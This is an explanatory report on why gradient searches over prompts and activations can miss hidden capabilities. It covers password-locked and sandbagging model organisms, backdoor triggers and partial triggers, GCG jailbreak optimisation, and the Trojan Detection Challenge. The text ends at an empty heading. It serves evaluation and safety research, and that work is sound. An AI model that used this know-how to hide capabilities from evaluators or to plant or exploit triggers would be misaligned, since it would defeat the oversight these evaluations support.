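# Why gradient search over prompts and activations can miss capabilities a model has

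## What a gradient search does and what its failure is taken to show

Evaluators use gradient-based elicitation when they suspect that a language model can perform a task that it does not perform when simply asked. If they have the model's weights, the numbers set during training, an optimisation algorithm can use them to search for an input, or a change to the model's internal state, that makes the model perform the task. If the algorithm finds one, that largely settles whether the model can do the task. If it finds nothing, either the model cannot do the task or the search missed an input or change that would have worked. Developers use negative results as evidence that a model is safe to release, so it matters how often a search misses a capability the model has.

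### Tokens, loss and gradient

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. The model first replaces each token in the prompt with its embedding, and the network's layers then transform these vectors one layer at a time. The vectors produced along the way are the model's activations. They are carried mainly by the residual stream, which *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes as a running total to which each layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

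In a small made-up example, a model gets the question "7 × 8 =" with one free slot in front of it, and only four words can go in the slot. Each word's embedding has two numbers, where a real one has thousands. With "the" in the slot, the model gives the correct next token, "56", a probability of 5 per cent. The search works by reducing a single number, called the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, here −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. This loss falls towards zero as the probability of "56" approaches 1.

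The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the numbers in the slot's embedding. If the gradient is (−2, 1), a small increase in the first number lowers the loss, and the same increase in the second raises it about half as much. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes these slopes for every slot in one backward pass.

### What counts as having a capability

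If the vocabulary in the miniature example had included "56", putting it in the slot might well have lowered the loss the most, but that would not have shown whether the model can multiply. A definition of capability has to exclude cases like this.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability when it responds well across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability when it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not in effect supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot contain a French–English dictionary. If a prompt that works exists but the evaluator does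 not know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter standard than Greenblatt and colleagues. It defines a capability by average performance over a whole distribution of questions and prompts, and requires the capability to survive small changes of wording. This would exclude a task that a model performs only when given one odd string of twenty tokens, which Greenblatt and colleagues would count. Their standard is better for anyone worried about misuse, since a user needs only one prompt that works. However, it also makes the absence of a capability hard to show because, as they point out, a hard-to-find prompt might always exist.

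The rest of this report uses a slightly broader version of their definition. A capability is a task the model can do reliably under some allowed prompt or edit that does not itself supply the answer. Edits include changes to activations, which their definition leaves out. Which prompts and edits are allowed depends on the threat. A member of the public can only type tokens, while someone who has stolen the weights can change anything.

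Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, whereas teaching gives it a new one. The two are hard to separate strictly, because a language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any string, so almost nothing is completely outside its range. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define the boundary by what a model can produce in practice, within finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation, which they call its accessible support. A method elicits capabilities if it makes behaviours inside this set more frequent, and creates them if it enlarges the set. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a latent capability and an absent one can start from identical scores, so an evaluator may not be able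 to tell them apart from behaviour alone.

### Three ways to search

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, give the search problem a compact form. Let *z* be a prompt, *Y* the text the model generates after it, and *U* a function that scores the text. The objective is the expected score,

J(z) = E[U(Y)], with Y sampled from the model given z,

and the problem is to find the *z*, within a set of allowed prompts, that makes J(z) largest. They worked with miniature models whose vocabulary has two tokens. A prompt of six tokens can then take only 64 forms, and they scored all of them. At fifty tokens there are about 10^15 forms and they could not. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a common size for models of a few years ago, twenty free slots allow roughly 10^90 prompts. Something has to guide the search.

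J itself is a poor guide. Estimating it takes many generated texts, and a gradient does not pass easily through the random choice of each token. Most searches therefore lower a stand-in, the loss on a target text that the evaluator has written in advance:

L(z) = −log p(target | z).

The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Whether lowering L raises J depends on how well the evaluator chose the target.

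**Greedy coordinate gradient** is the best-known search over hard prompts, which consist of real vocabulary tokens. Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to get past chatbots' refusals. It looks for a suffix to a request that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, but the same search can be run with any target text.

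Gradient search can't be applied directly to tokens because they are discrete, and there is no small step from "the" towards "exam". GCG gets round this by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT*, looking up a row in the embedding table has no derivative, but multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same row and does have one. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how the loss would change if that token were put in.

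1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get these estimates for every free position.
2. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Build a batch of *B* new prompts. Each differs from the current prompt in one token, at a random position, with a random replacement from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all *B* prompts, compute the true loss of each, and make the best one the new current prompt.

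In the miniature, with two words on the shortlist, the first round looks like this:

| Word in the slot | Embedding | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (0.2, 0.4) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| solve | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| exam | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| banana | (−0.6, 0.5) | 4.7 | not tested |

"Solve" has the best gradient estimate, but "exam" does best in the exact test, so GCG moves to "exam". GCG needs the exact test because the estimate comes from a straight line drawn at "the" and can be badly wrong for words far from it. The test also takes most of the compute. According to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), finding the candidates takes one forward and one backward pass, and checking them takes *B* more forward passes. "Banana" is never tested, so if it were the word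 that worked, this round would not reveal it.

Zou and colleagues used 20 free tokens, a shortlist of 256, a batch of 512 and 500 rounds, which comes to 256,000 tests per run. The published algorithm adopts the best prompt in each batch even when it is worse than the current one, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

A **soft prompt** consists of vectors that need not match the embedding of any token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few such vectors in front of the embedded input and adjusted them by gradient descent, that is, by repeated small steps against the gradient, while keeping the model's weights fixed. In the miniature example, a step of size 0.1 from "the" at (0.2, 0.4) leads to (0.4, 0.3), which is not the embedding of any word.

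A soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers in the largest model tested, which has 11 billion weights. On the same model, a prompt of a hundred vectors trained for 30,000 steps matched the scores of full fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. So many adjustable numbers, fitted to labelled examples, can carry information about the task into the model, and a soft prompt may therefore succeed partly by teaching the model the task. Because it can teach a little as well as elicit, its failure is, other things equal, somewhat better evidence that the model lacks the capability than the failure of a method that can only elicit.

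**Steering vectors.** The third search leaves the prompt unchanged and works further inside the network. The evaluator adds a steering vector to the activations at some layer while the model runs, and the remaining layers process the altered state as usual. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common method that involves no search, which takes the difference between the average activations over two contrasting groups of examples. But an evaluator can also learn the vector by gradient descent, like a soft prompt. If *h* is the activation, *w* the steering vector and α a fixed strength, the layer's state becomes *h* + α*w*. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that the gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is α times the gradient with respect to the activation, so training can push *w* in any direction in the residual stream.

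*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training such vectors raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. A vector at the second-to-last layer raised it more than a vector at the last layer. The evaluator has to pick the layer before the search begins.

### The argument from a failed search

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rest on inability arguments, which claim that a system is safe because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. An earlier paper, *Safety Cases* (2024), describes the usual steps. Testers design tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity and show that the model fails them even after fine-tuning. A separate premise is that fine-tuning reliably elicits whatever the model can do on those tasks. That premise is a weak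 point, which the EU's code of practice for AI also addresses. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation.

An evaluator who replaces fine-tuning with a gradient search needs a matching premise about the search. Taken apart, it is really four:

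1. The space of prompts or edits under search contains one that reveals the capability, if the model has it.
2. The objective improves on the way to that prompt or edit.
3. The optimiser gets there within its budget.
4. The success check recognises the capability when it appears.

If all four premises hold, a search on a model with the capability would have succeeded, so a failed search means the model lacks the capability. This reasoning is valid, but the failure doesn't show which premise, if any, was false.

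The evaluator's choice of search space determines whether it contains a solution. A twenty-token suffix cannot spell out a forty-token trigger. A steering vector may fail at layer 10 when one at layer 20 would have worked. On some models, no edit along a single direction at a single layer works, as Tan and colleagues found with one kind of test model. When the space contains no solution, more computing time does not help.

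The premise about the objective concerns how the loss changes between the starting point and the solution. The loss may stay flat until the whole trigger is in place, so that the gradient gives no information about the trigger. Or the loss may fall steadily toward a different result. Zou and colleagues noted the second problem when choosing their target: if the target is only the first word of an agreement, a suffix can lower the loss by cancelling the original request and asking for a joke, to which the model also agrees.

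In the same paper, Zou and colleagues measured how much the choice of optimiser matters. They gave several algorithms the same task, making a model output an exact string from a fixed list, with 20 free tokens and 500 steps each. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, PEZ and GBDA, which work through continuous versions of the prompt, succeeded on none of the strings. AutoPrompt, GCG's direct ancestor, succeeded on 25 per cent and GCG on 88 per cent. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3 per cent and GCG on 57 per cent. The AutoPrompt and GCG algorithms differ only slightly. AutoPrompt picks one position in the prompt per round and tries its whole batch of candidate tokens there, while GCG spreads the batch over all positions.

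Repeating a fixed string is hardly a capability, but the search problem is the same. An evaluator using only AutoPrompt would have wrongly concluded, for at least 63 per cent of the strings, that no suffix could make Vicuna produce them. GCG also failed on 12 per cent of the strings, and the experiment does not show whether any twenty-token suffix would have worked for those.

The success check is probably the easiest of the four to repair. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against reading a single failed item as a missing capability, since unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in extracting the answer can produce the same failure. An optimised prompt makes this worse because it may also make the model answer in a strange format or drift off topic after a correct first line. An evaluator can guard against part of this by testing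 whether the check accepts correct answers in odd formats.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations in general can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A successful search shows that the model has the capability as long as the check is sound and the prompt does not supply the answer, whereas inferring from a failed search that the capability is absent requires all four premises. A failure is still evidence, but its strength depends on how often this sort of search misses. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes this point in a checklist for developers, which advises them to reassess their confidence in their own methods if comparable ones have under-elicited before.

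### Models in which a miss is visible

Nobody can count the capabilities a search misses in an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the model could have done. Greenblatt and colleagues note that only a few natural cases of failed elicitation are known, so they made models with a known hidden capability. They trained these password-locked models on answers from a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and on answers from a much weaker model when it doesn't. For example, a trained model may write good code with the password and poor code without it. A tester without the password then tries to get the good code out. A failed attempt counts as a miss, because the model's answers with the password show that it has the capability.

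Misses can also be partial, and Tan and colleagues use a score that allows for this. It divides the accuracy an intervention gains by the accuracy the lock had taken away:

R = (accuracy under the intervention − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy).

If a model scores 30 per cent when locked, 80 per cent with the password and 45 per cent under the best edit a search finds, R is 0.3, and the search has not recovered 70 per cent of the hidden performance.

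A password lock also helps identify which premise failed. The tester can see whether the success check works by running it on answers the model gives with the password. If the search can write tokens wherever the password goes, the space certainly contains a solution, the password itself. Greenblatt and colleagues put the password both before and after the question, so a search that only adds a suffix lacks this guarantee. It could not reproduce the password, though some other suffix might happen to work. If the check works and the space contains a solution, a failed search must be due to the objective or the optimiser.

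The circuit-broken model is a harder test for searches that edit activations. It starts as a password-locked model, and further training makes the activations in a band of middle layers differ from their earlier values whenever the password is absent.

It is unsettled how far any of this applies to models that nobody locked on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning within the conversation. That caution is about elicitation by training. With a search over prompts, password-locked models could plausibly be harder to elicit, because a password is one arbitrary string among an astronomical number, while a model that holds back for a more ordinary reason might respond to many different prompts.

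## Searches that missed an answer known to exist

Testing a search on a password-locked model is one kind of known-answer test. The experimenter makes sure that the search space contains a solution, then runs the search without giving it that solution. The search passes if it finds any working prompt, even a different one. Because a solution is known to exist, every failure is due to the search.

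An experimenter can also guarantee a solution without a password by running a prompt through a model, keeping the output and hiding the prompt. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) presents an algorithm for recovering the hidden prompt in the strict setting where only the exact original input counts. Another way is to try many random prompts until one produces something unusual.

### A test built by brute force

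Carlini, Nasr and colleagues took the bulk approach in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), after getting a result they could not interpret. They had tried to make language models produce toxic words by using two optimisers to choose up to thirty tokens of the user's message. ARCA, which Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, swaps single tokens and, like GCG, uses gradients to choose which swaps to test. GBDA keeps a table of probabilities for every token at every position, adjusts the table by gradient descent and draws prompts from it. With the free tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts on GPT-2, a small older model, but in only 8 per cent on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output. GBDA succeeded in 16 per cent on GPT-2 and 1 per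 cent on Vicuna. The low rates on Vicuna could mean either that it was robust or that the optimisers were weak, and there was no way to tell which from these results.

Carlini and colleagues built tests with guaranteed solutions, using GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. They took snippets of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", it will probably close the bracket instead. The researchers kept snippets with rare exceptions like this and made the rarest output the target. They fixed the target's prevalence at one in a million, meaning that about one random sequence in a million produces it.

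The optimiser then had to find any sequence that produced the target. The eight sets of tests used between 2 and 20 free tokens. When the pass rates were very low, Carlini and colleagues gave the optimisers more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Free tokens, compared with the known solution | Tests ARCA solved | Tests GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
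| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100 per cent, but only because the tests consist of cases that brute force had already solved.

At a prevalence of one in a million, many solutions exist because there are so many possible token sequences. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and roughly 2,500 of them work at that prevalence. With twenty free tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences and 10^88 solutions. ARCA usually found none of these solutions. By contrast, a lock that opens only for one exact string of twenty tokens has a prevalence of about one in 10^94.

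ARCA's small search budget may partly explain its failures. Jones and colleagues ran it for at most 50 iterations with 32 candidates, and if Carlini and colleagues stayed near those settings, it tested far fewer prompts than brute force did. Ten thousand random guesses would solve one of these tests only about 1 per cent of the time, so the gradients were probably helping. The tests were also harder for ARCA because the snippet sits between the tokens it can change and the output, whereas Jones and colleagues designed it to control the text right up to the output. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but the same constraint applies to chatbots, where a fixed marker always separates the user's message from the reply. Neither point changes the finding that ARCA missed solutions that existed.

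In the same paper, gradient search succeeded on images. Carlini and colleagues ran gradient descent on the pixels of images given to open models that accept both images and text, and got toxic output every time within 500 steps. Pixel values are nearly continuous, unlike tokens, but that alone can't explain the contrast with the GPT-2 tests, because the models and the task also differed and no answer was known in advance. The result does show that some input vectors make these models produce toxic output. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser might achieve the same with words.

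### What stronger optimisers changed

GCG appeared a month later and largely confirmed the conjecture. In the string-forcing test by Zou and colleagues, it succeeded on Vicuna 88 per cent of the time, with targets averaging 16 tokens. ARCA had succeeded 8 per cent of the time with targets of one to three tokens. The two experiments used different targets and surrounding conversations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that the June result was mostly a failure of the optimisers and not evidence that Vicuna was robust.

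GCG misses answers too. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) started with a known prompt and a set of documents that a model had written in response to it, then used GCG to search for a prompt with the same effect. The paper scored each new prompt by how far the model's output distribution under it was from the distribution under the original, so the original would score zero. GPT-4 also guessed at the prompt after reading the documents. Without that guess as a starting point, GCG did about as well as GPT-4. When it started from the guess, it did much better than either had alone. So better prompts existed and GCG could reach them, but it generally didn't without GPT-4's guess.

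*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The task is to make models of about 7 billion weights produce ten random tokens by choosing fifteen tokens of the prompt. A solution should exist, because the prompt is longer than the target and could, for example, instruct the model to repeat it. This argument is plausible, but Carlini and colleagues had an actual prompt for each test. Panfilov and colleagues ran 33 published optimisers and tuned the settings of the best 25. They then had an AI coding agent write new optimisers, and under the same compute limit its best one reached a loss ten times lower than the best tuned method. A lower loss doesn't mean the task was solved, but it shows that the published methods had stopped well short of what was attainable. Only one of the AI agents in the experiments, GPT-5.5, found the solution of instructing the model to repeat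 the target.

The choice of optimiser still matters on newer models. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) gave 14 optimisers equal compute on four open models with between 8 and 26 billion weights and ranked them by the loss they reached. Two variants of GCG came top, with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5. GCG itself averaged about 4.5, and GBDA ranked near the bottom. A copy of the top-ranked variant that used random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5, close to GCG. The gradient does help, since the original ranked about two places higher than this copy, but much of the success of these searches seems to come from computing the exact loss for many token swaps. The ranks don't show how often the best optimiser misses the lowest possible loss, because nobody knows what that loss is on these tasks.

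### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In 2023 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition whose stated purpose was to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality in language models (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, 2023). The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, so that certain innocent-looking sentences, called triggers, set off certain harmful outputs, such as a damaging terminal command. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 outputs. Teams received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

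The organisers' forcing score measured how closely the model's output after a submitted trigger matched the planted output. Their recall score measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones, by counting shared words and phrases.

The teams did extremely well at forcing the model to produce the planted outputs. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report that their team, which won the smaller model's detection track, forced every planted output on its own machines. Its official scores were 97 and 98 per cent because of a numerical discrepancy. The team used GCG with a changed objective that concentrates on the least likely token of the target. Tuning GCG's settings also cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

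Every team failed on recall, because none scored above 17 per cent and random inputs score 14 to 16 per cent through chance overlaps in wording. Maloyan and colleagues likewise found that the top methods did about as well as sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers.

To find out why, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at planted triggers and checked whether it moved away from them. In the final version of the smaller model, about 33 per cent of these triggers were local optima, meaning that GCG found no single-token swap that improved on them. In the version that teams had received for development, only 5.5 per cent were. Fifty rounds of GCG from the planted triggers cut the loss by about 30 per cent in the final model and 70 per cent in the development model.

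The fault lay with the objective. For two-thirds of the planted triggers in the final model, a single swap gave a lower loss. Those triggers therefore weren't the best prompts by that measure, and an optimiser with unlimited time would not have chosen them. Straznickas and colleagues tried several changes to the objective to make it favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

They also found that GCG succeeded much faster when the search for one output started from the planted trigger of an unrelated output rather than from random text, sometimes within one to three rounds. They couldn't explain why. Real evaluators won't usually have a planted trigger to start from, so the slower runs from random text are a better guide to what they would experience.

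### Any trigger, or the planted one

The competition teams did not find the planted triggers, but they found others that worked. Finding any working trigger is enough to detect a capability, provided one condition holds.

Suppose a locked model solves chess puzzles only when the prompt contains a password. A search finds a string that looks nothing like the password but gets the model to solve puzzles it has never seen. The evaluator has found the capability, but the search would score close to zero on recall of the password.

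A successful search shows that the model has a capability only if the prompt also makes it solve new puzzles. If the evaluator writes out the solution to one puzzle and searches for a prompt that makes the model output it, the search may well succeed even if the model can't play chess at all. Optimising the prompt on some problems and testing it on others guards against this. Zou and colleagues forced long exact strings out of models in which nobody had planted anything. By the same reasoning, the near-perfect forcing scores in the competition don't show that the teams detected the trojans, since GCG might have drawn many of the same outputs from the untouched Pythia models. The teams also knew exactly which outputs to look for, which an evaluator hunting for an unknown hidden behaviour would not.

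The planted trigger itself matters when someone needs to know what would set off the behaviour in ordinary use, or who planted the trigger. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting whether somebody has tampered with a model is probably much easier than reconstructing the trigger, though the competition did not test that.

### A search space of 64 prompts

All these experiments had too many possible prompts to check every one. Baker and colleagues avoided that problem with their miniature two-token models, where they could compare GCG's answer with all 64 possible prompts.

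The experiments used two trained networks. One learned from sequences of coin flips, each with its own unknown bias. The other learned from sequences in which each token's probabilities depend on the previous token. The main task was to find a prompt after which the network's next four tokens would follow a chosen pattern of probabilities. The second task was to find prompts that make the network write balanced brackets, with one token read as an opening bracket and the other as a closing bracket.

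They compared GCG with their own method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, which never computes a gradient through the network. It samples long sequences from the network once to learn what kinds of sequence the network predicts. It then uses those samples to work out what kind of prompt would shift the predictions towards high-scoring continuations, and converts the result into tokens. The table shows the more precise of its two versions, averaged over ten runs. Ranks are out of 64, with 1 the best, and the bracket scores are the probability of a balanced output.

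| Network and task | Prompt length | GCG | New method | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, match a pattern | 6 | rank 1 on every target | rank 1 on every target | rank 1 |
| Dependent tokens, match a pattern | 6 | average rank 4.9 to 16.1, depending on target | average rank 1.0 to 5.6 | rank 1 |
| Dependent tokens, balanced brackets | 6 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Dependent tokens, balanced brackets | 50 | 0.61 | 0.01 | unknown |

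GCG missed answers at six tokens despite having enough computing time. Each run could take up to 12 rounds of up to six tests, or 72 tests, which is more than the number of possible prompts. But a run tested only swaps that the gradient favoured, and it stopped as soon as none of them improved the score. So a run could end because any single swap would have made the score worse, or because the gradient pointed away from a swap that would have helped. Results varied widely between runs, as one would expect if the outcome depended on the random starting prompt.

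At fifty tokens the bracket result reversed. The new method depends on a fixed set of samples, and with long prompts only about 7 per cent of the set carries any weight, down from about 22 per cent at six tokens, which makes its estimates unreliable. An optimiser that fails for a different reason can still catch what GCG misses, so an evaluator may gain more from running both than from running either for twice as long.

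### Do these results carry over to large models?

One fair objection is that most of this evidence comes from toy settings. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the optimisers that failed on it are obsolete. With a two-token vocabulary, each position has only one possible swap, so GCG has almost nothing to shortlist. Large models also follow instructions in plain language, so a huge number of different prompts may elicit the same capability, and a search needs to find only one. The bracket result supports this objection, since GCG did much better once it had fifty tokens to work with.

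Carlini and colleagues argued that the bias runs in the other direction. GPT-2 is easier to attack than a chatbot, so an optimiser that fails on GPT-2 should do no better on a harder model. Their own results for ARCA fit this argument, with a success rate of 84 per cent on GPT-2 and 8 per cent on Vicuna. But Vicuna differs from GPT-2 in safety training as well as size, and the results concern toxic words, which safety training suppresses. They are therefore weak evidence of how size alone affects a search for other capabilities, such as hidden skill at mathematics.

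The objection is right about rates. The 11.1 per cent figure comes from ARCA on GPT-2, with targets of one particular rarity, so it doesn't show that gradient searches miss nine capabilities in ten. The objection is much weaker against the claim that a search can miss an answer within its reach. Panfilov and colleagues found that the published optimisers fell well short on models with 7 billion weights, which are much larger than GPT-2 but still small compared with the leading models. Scale also doesn't easily explain the six-token misses, because GCG failed there even though its budget was large enough to cover the whole search space. A larger vocabulary adds ways to reach a solution, but it also adds token swaps that the search never tests.

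An evaluator therefore can't reuse a miss rate from any of these experiments. They have to measure the rate for their own search with known-answer tests on the model under evaluation, using the same optimiser, objective and budget as the real search. Carlini and colleagues made a similar recommendation in 2023, that an attack should at least pass their tests before anyone treats it as reliable. But their targets had a prevalence of one in a million, so a search that passes their tests could still miss a capability that far fewer prompts elicit.

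## Local minima, flat regions and narrow triggers

Searches miss working prompts partly because such prompts are rare. Gradient searches follow the loss from one prompt to the next, so their success also depends on how the loss changes between the starting prompt and one that works. A search can stop early because every available step makes the loss worse, or wander because no step changes it.

### Dips, basins and plateaus

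A loss is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The function (x − 3)² is an example, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches its lowest point, at x = 3, from any start. A nonconvex loss can have several dips of different depths, as this one does:

f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x

The lowest point of f is near x = −1.04, where f is about −1.31. A shallower dip reaches its bottom near x = 0.96, where f is about −0.71. This is a local minimum, because a small step in either direction raises f. All starting points to the right of about x = 0.08 form its basin, meaning that gradient descent from any of them ends at this minimum. A run that begins in the basin won't reach the lower dip however long it continues, but a restart to the left of the basin will.

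In a flat region the loss hardly changes in any direction, so the gradient is close to zero and its direction may be unrelated to where the solution is. A restart helps only if it lands outside the region, which almost no restart will do if the region covers almost the whole search space.

Neural networks generally have nonconvex losses. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem this causes for detecting backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An optimiser looking for a trigger always settles in some local minimum, even if the model has no backdoor. The pattern it finds is a false alarm if the model is clean, and may barely overlap with the planted trigger if the model is backdoored. An evaluator therefore learns little about whether a model has a backdoor, or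 what its trigger is, just from seeing a search settle.

### Prompts that no single swap improves

For hard prompts, the smallest possible change is to swap one token. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) defines the discrete counterpart of a local minimum, which it calls a discrete stall. A prompt x is at a stall if

L(x with the token at position t replaced by v) ≥ L(x)

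for every position t and every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model solves a puzzle well after a German greeting and poorly after an English one, and that a greeting that mixes the two languages disrupts its performance. The greeting has two free slots, and no word outside the table helps.

| First slot | Second slot | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| good | morning | 2.0 |
| guten | morning | 2.6 |
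| good | Morgen | 2.4 |
| guten | Morgen | 0.3 |

A search that starts at "good morning" and accepts only improvements stops immediately, because the solution is two swaps away and either swap alone raises the loss.

Testing pairs of swaps would solve this example, but the number of tests quickly becomes impractical. With twenty free slots and a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt has about a million single swaps and about 475 billion double ones. GCG can't even cover the single swaps. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each prompt has about 640,000 of them, and a full run with the settings of Zou and colleagues makes only 256,000 tests. So a run that has stopped improving may not be at a local minimum.

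The published version of GCG sometimes accepts a worse prompt, so it can leave a local minimum, but it can also return to it right away. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses GCG to look for short texts that a scoring model rates very high or very low, and reports that the original algorithm is prone to loops on sequences of two to five tokens.

### A five-token password

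What a search can find depends heavily on whether a partly correct prompt lowers the loss. Suppose a model is locked with a password of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the search can choose the tokens in the five positions where the password goes.

In the easy case, each correct token lowers the loss whatever is in the other positions. The search can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best and move to the next. Five positions need at most 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 tests, about as many as one GCG run makes, and a useful gradient would reduce that number.

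In the hard case, nothing changes until all five tokens are correct. A prompt with four correct tokens has the same loss as a prompt with none, so the gradient gives no information about the password. Using earlier results to choose the next prompt doesn't help either, because each failed test would have given the same result whichever of the untested strings was the password. There are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible strings. If the password was picked at random, a search that tests *n* different prompts finds it with probability *n* / (3 × 10²³), which is less than one in 10¹⁸ for 256,000 tests.

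In an intermediate case, the password might consist of a two-token word and a three-token word, and completing either one lowers the loss. The search can then look for the words separately, which takes at most 50,000² + 50,000³ tests.

| What lowers the loss | Most tests needed | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct token | 250,000 | a quarter of a second |
| Each complete word | about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 years |
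| Only the whole password | about 3 × 10²³ | about 10 billion years |

Nearly all the search effort goes into the largest block of tokens that must be right at the same time, and the length of the password matters much less.

### Why trained networks usually give partial credit

Real triggers are probably nearer the easy case. A model learns its trigger from a limited number of examples, and a network that responds to part of the trigger may fit those examples about as well as one that checks every token.

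The loss can also change long before the behaviour does. If one correct token raises the probability of the target text from one in a billion to one in a million, the loss falls from 20.7 to 13.8, but nobody reading the model's answers will notice a difference. A search that uses the loss can exploit that drop.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random subsets of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. On the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an evaluator can't easily predict how strongly a given model will respond to part of a trigger.

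Other experiments show the same thing to varying degrees. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99 per cent of the time and "seriously" alone 21 per cent. With longer triggers, keeping more of the words could raise the success rate. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) used the trigger "James Bond". Replacing one word with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", lowered the success rate, though it remained notable. Reversing the words to "Bond James" lowered it much more. The substitutes that worked have embeddings close to the original's, which should help a gradient search because its estimates are most accurate over short distances.

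*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that triggers other than the planted one also worked, as in the Trojan Detection Challenge. It also found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Triggers can leak in this way even after training meant to prevent it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes three models trained to give dangerous advice about extreme sports only when a certain password is present, with wrong passwords among the training examples. Altered spellings and some wrong passwords still triggered the behaviour. The most effective variant raised the danger score above the original model's by 0.30 to 0.55, depending on the model. The prompts also contained a sentence describing the rule, and on one model that sentence triggered the behaviour without any password, so similarity to the password can't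 explain the whole effect.

### Where partial credit runs out

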